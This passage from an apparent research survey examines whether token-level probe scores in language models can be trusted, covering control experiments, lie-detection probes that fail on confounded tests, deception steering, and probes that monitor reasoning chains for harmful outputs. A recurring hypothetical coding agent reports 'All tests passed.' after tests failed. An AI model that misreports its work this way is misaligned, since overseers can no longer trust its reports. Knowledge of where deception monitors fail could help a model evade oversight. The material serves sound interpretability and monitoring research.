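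The methods also favoured particular tokens. BERT had less of this lexical bias than ModernBERT on average, but more position bias. Bias can persist even when there is a real signal. The classifiers almost perfectly recognised texts made of three sentences that each expressed a cause, but attributions for BERT still slightly favoured the last sentence, even though every set of sentences appeared in all six orders.

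On the punctuation texts, comprehensiveness and sufficiency lay between −0.07 and 0.01 for every method, so neither metric showed that plain gradients were the most biased. These values are correct, because removing a word doesn't lower the score of a classifier that has learned nothing. But a comprehensiveness near zero could also result from bad highlights on a good classifier, or from redundant words, so it should be reported with the classifier's accuracy.

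Kamp and colleagues looked only at the highest-scoring token in each text, however low that score was, so a heat map of the scores on a fixed colour scale might have been almost white.

### Random, shuffled, re-initialised and refitted controls

Four controls make the results for a probe much easier to interpret.

One check is to remove random sets of tokens, each the same size as the high-scoring set, and compare the damage. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* did this with passages of written reasoning by Qwen3-4B on two sets of mathematics problems. Deleting the high-scoring passages caused only 1.5% and 1.1% more damage than deleting random ones. Deleting low-scoring passages caused less damage than deleting random ones, so the scores ranked the passages in the right order but added little. A single random draw is too noisy, and DeYoung and colleagues averaged ten.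 Matching the kind of token also helps. If the high-scoring tokens are all nouns and half the random ones are punctuation, the comparison partly measures the difference between nouns and punctuation.

**Shuffled labels.** The researcher shuffles the sentence labels, trains the same kind of probe on them and draws its heat maps. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit 1,000 sentences with random labels, but it learns nothing about the topic. Its token scores can still be larger at some positions than at others because activations differ in size. The signs of these scores change from one shuffle to the next, so the researcher averages their absolute values at each position over many shuffles. If the real probe's scores are large only where this average is also large, they may depend more on the size of the activations than on the label.

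Re-initialising the language model, which means replacing its learned parameters with random ones, shows how well a probe can do without anything the model learned. Finke and colleagues tried this with their story probes on a 35-million-parameter model. The probes reached only about 40% relative accuracy on the fully re-initialised model, still better than chance, and kept 50% to 80% when only the attention was ablated. The probes clearly depended on what the model had learned, but much of the accuracy survived without learned context mixing, so individual words must have carried a good part of the labels. Finke and colleagues compared only accuracy, but the same test works for heat maps, because a random network still gives different words different activations, which a probe can use to recognise vocabulary. If a heat map looks the same on the trained and random networks, what the model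 learned has added nothing to it, and it shows only which words go with the label in the training data.

**Refitted probes.** To test whether token scores are stable, the researcher retrains the probe on resampled sentences and correlates the token scores of every pair of probes within each held-out text. The two sets of weights in the non-uniqueness example gave "The film was dreadful." the same logit, but the Spearman correlation between their six token scores is only 0.14. Stability can also vary between tasks, as it did when Mohebbi and colleagues retrained their classifiers. The researcher should also report the correlation between the probes' sentence logits. If the logits correlate at 0.98 and the token scores at 0.5, the sentence labels are reliable but the token colours are not. Refitting also gives every token a range of scores, and a display can leave a token white when that range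 includes the reference score.

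## What token scores show about the model's own reasoning

Suppose a coding agent reports "All tests passed." after two tests have failed, and a deception probe gives its highest token score to "passed". The model was deceiving the user at that word only if the activation there contains readable information about deception, the model itself represents deception there, and it uses that representation to produce its output. Removal tests on the probe's score can't show that the model uses the representation, because they don't measure what the model writes.

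### Which property the score tracks

A high score means an activation lies far along the direction that separated the training examples. If honest and dishonest examples also differed in some other way, the probe may have learned that difference instead.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, checked eight published lie-detection probes for this problem, one of them in two versions. Three language models answered factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role that contradicts the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted the model's consistent answer as an assistant.

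Most of the probes ranked the lies correctly when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But every lie then follows a role-play prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. The team therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same role-play prompt. They then built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that normally accompanies it:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward false answers, which makes a false answer the more likely continuation.
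- In the belief test, the prompt describes a persona who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- In the compliance test, the model must give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the false one, "[11]", follows it.

The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe's training examples | Own prompts | Same role-play prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
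|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with an incentive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
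| The team's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranks the answers backwards. All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance on the compliance test, and the exception had ranked the original answers backwards (AUROC 0.196). A heat map from such a probe would probably colour "(13)" as more deceptive than "[11]". A high score at "passed" could likewise mean that the agent had broken an instruction or written something improbable.

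The new probe's training data include prompts that order the model to give false answers, so falsehood no longer correlates with disobedience or low likelihood. This makes its perfect scores on the three tests unsurprising, and its AUROC of 0.976 with shared role-play prompts is better evidence. The probe reads only the marker that ends the model's turn, so it doesn't locate the lie within the answer. Other confounders probably remain. With Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but had an AUROC of only 0.171 with shared role-play prompts.

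Whether some of these cases count as failures depends on the definition of lying, since a model playing a flat-earther isn't clearly deceiving anyone. But putting an answer in square brackets doesn't make it honest under any definition.

Probes can still detect more than keywords. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise whether a request needs outside information, needs further processing such as a calculation, or asks for a change such as a booking. They then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that a live inventory check is needed, but the request already contains the answer.

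When a request's wording obscured a property, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified that property correctly 79.09% of the time. Three text-only classifiers, based on word counts, character sequences and sentence embeddings, scored 61.82% to 62.27%. This agrees with the earlier lexical check on TokenScore, which found only a weak match between token scores and characteristic words. The misleading wording still affected the probes, which got all three properties right for 94.0% of ordinary requests but only 60.5% of misleading ones.

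### What the model represents and what the probe works out

A probe can be accurate because it has learned to infer a property from simpler information in the activation. For example, a probe for parts of speech could identify each word and memorise its usual part of speech, even if the model never represented parts of speech.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. They gave each word a random part-of-speech label, the same one every time the word occurred. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can reproduce them only by recognising individual words. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%,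 so its high accuracy on the real labels is much weaker evidence about the model. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random labels to 80.6%, but on the real ones only to 97.2%.

Ranking layers by this gap, the probe's selectivity, can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4). A word's identity is probably easier to read from the first layer.

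*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control label never changes, so the best probe for the control task simply memorises each word's label. This is a fair objection to selectivity as a general measure of a probe's quality. But memorisation is the relevant concern for token maps, because a probe that recognises "bomb" may colour it red in any sentence.

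Circuit tracing can show what contributes to a probe's score. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's feed-forward layers with transcoders, networks that reproduce a layer's output from a small number of active features. Many of these features respond to a recognisable kind of text. The remaining paths between features are linear, so the team could trace each feature's contribution forward to the score of a probe. Researchers usually trace contributions to the logit of the next token instead.

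In Gemma-2-2B, two first-layer features carried most of the signal for toxicity. One responds to insults about mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs, so the toxicity probe's score depends heavily on vocabulary. The most informative feature for sentiment responded almost equally to positive and negative examples, and seems to detect the type of text rather than the opinion. For truthfulness, one of the most informative features responds to place names. Many of the false statements in the data put a city in the wrong country, so place names are a useful cue in this dataset but not in general.

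Such a graph shows how the signal arises and can reveal a bad probe. But it ends at the probe, so it doesn't show what the model's later layers do with the signal.

### Readable but unused

An activation can contain information that a probe extracts easily but the model's later layers don't use, just as the noise of a computer's fan reveals how hard the processor is working but plays no part in its computation.

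A highlight on a token also can't explain why the model wrote that token, because a language model chooses each token from the activation at the position before it. The agent chose "passed" using the activation at "tests". The red colour on "passed" reflects the activation at "passed" itself, and even if the model uses the information there, it can affect only what comes afterwards.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing information about it from BERT's activations. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, erased the directions the probe used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

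| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT apparently relied on parts of speech. A probe could read where phrases start with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did no harm. Removing grammatical dependencies took out 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. Without that control, the damage could be mistaken for evidence that BERT relied on dependencies. Across six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only 0.085.

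A property can also be useless for one task and useful for another. The table's results come from texts in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When a mask hid the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Their removal method was also imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random removal did more damage than this method in two of three cases, but never did more damage than either of two newer methods.

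More recent experiments compare the features a probe uses with those that affect the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely each matched the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's choice. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

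Removing 16 of the shared features changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe-only features therefore had much less effect than the shared ones, but more than random features. When the team ranked features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

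Palit and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their traced features. Removing the features found only in the toxicity probe's graph lowered its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the next token's graph changed that token every time but lowered the probe's score only to 101.8. Part of this result is expected, because the features were chosen for supporting the output that their removal changed. The small effect of each removal on the other output is more informative.

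The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's own features changed a quarter of next tokens. Next-token changes also capture only part of how the model uses a feature. In one of the paper's examples, a harassment report quotes an insult and continues with "The platform", after which the model may predict "removed". The model's representation of the insult could still affect what it writes a sentence later.

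Probe predictions can also differ greatly from the model's own answers. Choo and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B with four examples to classify the same requests. It classified all three properties correctly for 68.0% of them, compared with 94.0% for the probes. Only the probes were fully correct in 29.6% of cases, and only the model was in 3.6%. This suggests that the model doesn't fully use the information the probes detect, but the comparison is uneven because the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests. The team didn't test whether the model uses this information when it chooses a tool.

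### Directions that detect and directions that steer

A readable direction sometimes controls the output. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2-2B, which always wrapped its answer in extra formatting marks when asked for JSON data. They found a single direction that distinguished wrapped from clean answers, and adding it to the activations removed the marks every time. None of 100 random directions of the same length had any effect.

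The same approach failed for hallucination. A linear probe perfectly distinguished questions about invented places and facts from questions about real ones. The difference between the two groups' average activations also separated them perfectly, but steering with it made the model refuse less often and make up more. Steering with a direction based on cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", lowered the rate of made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. We therefore can't tell from high accuracy alone whether a direction will steer the model, fail to steer it or make the problem worse.

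How a researcher fits a probe can matter as much as which property it predicts. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes on Llama-2-7B to predict people's birth years from the activation at the last token of their names. They then copied the value along the probe's direction from one person's activation to another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved accordingly.

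An unregularised probe fitted the birth years best, with a squared error of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for a probe with a penalty on its weights. But swapping values along the unregularised probe's direction had practically no effect on the model. The mean squared error between the model's predicted decade and the second person's decade stayed at 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along the regularised probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direction trained specifically to change the output.

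An unregularised fit can give large weights to directions in which the activations barely vary, because even a tiny chance correlation with the target then requires a large weight. Testing on held-out names would have exposed the problem here, since the unregularised probe's error rose to 0.38. In a toy model, however, the unregularised probe predicted held-out data better and still had no effect. Besides changing the heat map, the penalty can therefore determine whether a probe's scores have any connection to the model's output. Emneby and colleagues studied probes that predict numbers, and their explanation doesn't yet cover logistic regression.

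The best token position for detecting deception may not be the best source of a steering direction. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. Another language model judged whether each reply was honest. A probe on the reply's tokens distinguished honest from deceptive replies with a balanced accuracy of 0.934, where chance is 0.5. A probe at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to reply, reached only 0.530, with an AUROC of 0.604.

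Yet directions computed at that last prompt token were the most effective for steering. In scenarios where the model had fabricated something, steering with the direction from spontaneous deception made 86.2% of replies honest. The direction from instructed deception at the same token made 96.6% honest, and random directions averaged 35%. A heat map of probe scores would not show this effect, because it would colour the reply and leave the last prompt token pale.

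This is possible because the difference between two averages can point in a useful direction even when the individual activations overlap too much for a probe to separate them. The result doesn't show that the model uses the last prompt token, because Luikham took the directions from that position but added them at every token, in layers 19 to 32, while the reported probes read layer 35. The test also included few fabricated replies, and the percentages would fit 25 and 28 out of 29.

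### Scores along a written chain of reasoning

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A probe can score every token of the chain, and the resulting curve looks like a record of the model's thinking. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied such curves in seven reasoning models. The probes used the prompt and the chain to predict whether the final response would be harmful, or whether the answer to a mathematics problem would be wrong.

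Single-token scores were too unstable to follow, changing by an average of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 from one token to the next. The team therefore computed the score from the largest value each of the probe's internal features had reached so far. For harmful responses, this raised the average AUROC from 72.0% with the last token alone to 92.5%.

The maxima make the curve smoother but harder to read as a sequence of events. A high feature value early in the chain stays in the calculation until a higher one replaces it, so a high score near the end may come from a sentence near the start. The curve can still fall, because a new maximum in one feature can count against the label.

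Predictions of harm improved gradually as the probe received more of the chain. A rising curve therefore shows that the outcome is becoming more predictable from the activations, possibly just because the chain now contains more text about the harmful request. A different model given the same chain might produce a similar curve, just as probes in Gupta and Buscaldi's experiment could use a model's activations to find errors in text that the model hadn't written.

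Predictions of mathematical errors were nearly at their best after 5% of the reasoning chain. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reasoning becomes unstable almost immediately. But the model has usually done little of the calculation by then, so the signal may instead reflect how hard the problem is. A high score at that point would then predict a mistake without showing where it happens.

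The curves seem to contain some information that the written reasoning doesn't show. In 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probes caught roughly 40% of these cases. This is useful for monitoring, but the experiments didn't change any activations, so the results don't show which parts of the reasoning produced the response.

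A token's position in the chain of thought can also affect the curve of scores. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* studies when an activation from a chain helps a model that answers without reasoning. Activations from earlier positions helped more often, so a probe could predict partly from position whether an activation would help. The probes still beat a control with labels shuffled within each position, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. Without such a control, a curve may rise or fall only because the probe is detecting position in the chain.

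*VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model towards shorter chains of thought and tested whether a probe could pick the right moments to pause the steering, to preserve useful doubts. The model answered 86.75% of problems correctly when the probe chose the pauses. Pausing at random points raised this to 87.75% and saved more tokens. Without the random comparison, readers might have credited the probe with preserving accuracy.

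### Testing the highlighted positions

To support the claim that a model uses the information a probe detects at the highlighted tokens, a researcher has to change the activations at those tokens and measure what the model writes. The model has to generate the measured text itself, after the highlighted tokens, so prewritten replies such as those in the T-shirt example don't qualify.

Let ŵ be the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and let H be the set of highlighted positions. At the probe's layer, the researcher changes each activation in H to

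h_i + c·ŵ

and lets the later layers run as usual. The number c sets the size of the change. It is negative if the aim is to make the activation look less deceptive. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses this kind of change at a single chosen position, with random vectors of the same length as a control.

Suppose a user asks the coding agent whether every test passed. The measure is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", and the probe has highlighted "passed" and the full stop in the earlier report. Invented results might look like this:

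| Change | "Yes" minus "No" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | – |
| Probe direction at the two highlighted positions | 1.1 | −1.9 |
| Probe direction at two other positions | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| Random direction at the two highlighted positions | 2.8 | −0.2 |

These results would support the claim. If the probe's direction had the same effect at other positions, the highlights would not show where the direction matters. If random directions had the same effect at the highlighted positions, the model would be sensitive to any disturbance there, and the result would not be evidence about deception. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* found roughly this pattern in puzzle-solving networks, where removing the probes' directions had about as much effect as removing random ones.

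The researcher should repeat both controls many times, as in removal tests. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers each position with a fixed probability, which is an easy way to generate random sets. Each set should contain as many positions as H, at similar distances from the output. The first token is a poor control because its activation can be so large that the same change hardly affects it.

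The size of the change matters too. Emneby and colleagues warn that pushing activations to values that never occur naturally can activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. Their swap avoids extreme values along the probe's direction by replacing h_i with

h_i + (ŵ·h_i′ − ŵ·h_i)ŵ,

where h_i′ is the activation at the matching position in another text, such as an honest report that all tests passed. The random changes should then have the same length as the swaps. The researcher should also check that the model still gives sensible answers. Tiwari and colleagues, for instance, confirmed that every answer was still "True" or "False" after their removals.

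Tigges and colleagues came close to this test when they erased a sentiment direction only at the commas in film reviews. Erasing the same direction at an equal number of other positions would show whether the commas mattered more than the other positions.

If the test finds no effect, the model may still use the property. *The Objective Decides* (2026) points out that when a network stores the same information along several directions, changing one leaves the other copies intact, so the measured effect is a lower bound. Copies at other positions cause the same problem. If the agent's activations at the failed tests in the log also contain the information, the model can use those to answer the user's question even after the researcher changes the activation at "passed". The researcher can look for such copies by changing more directions and positions, comparing each change with a random one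 of equal size.
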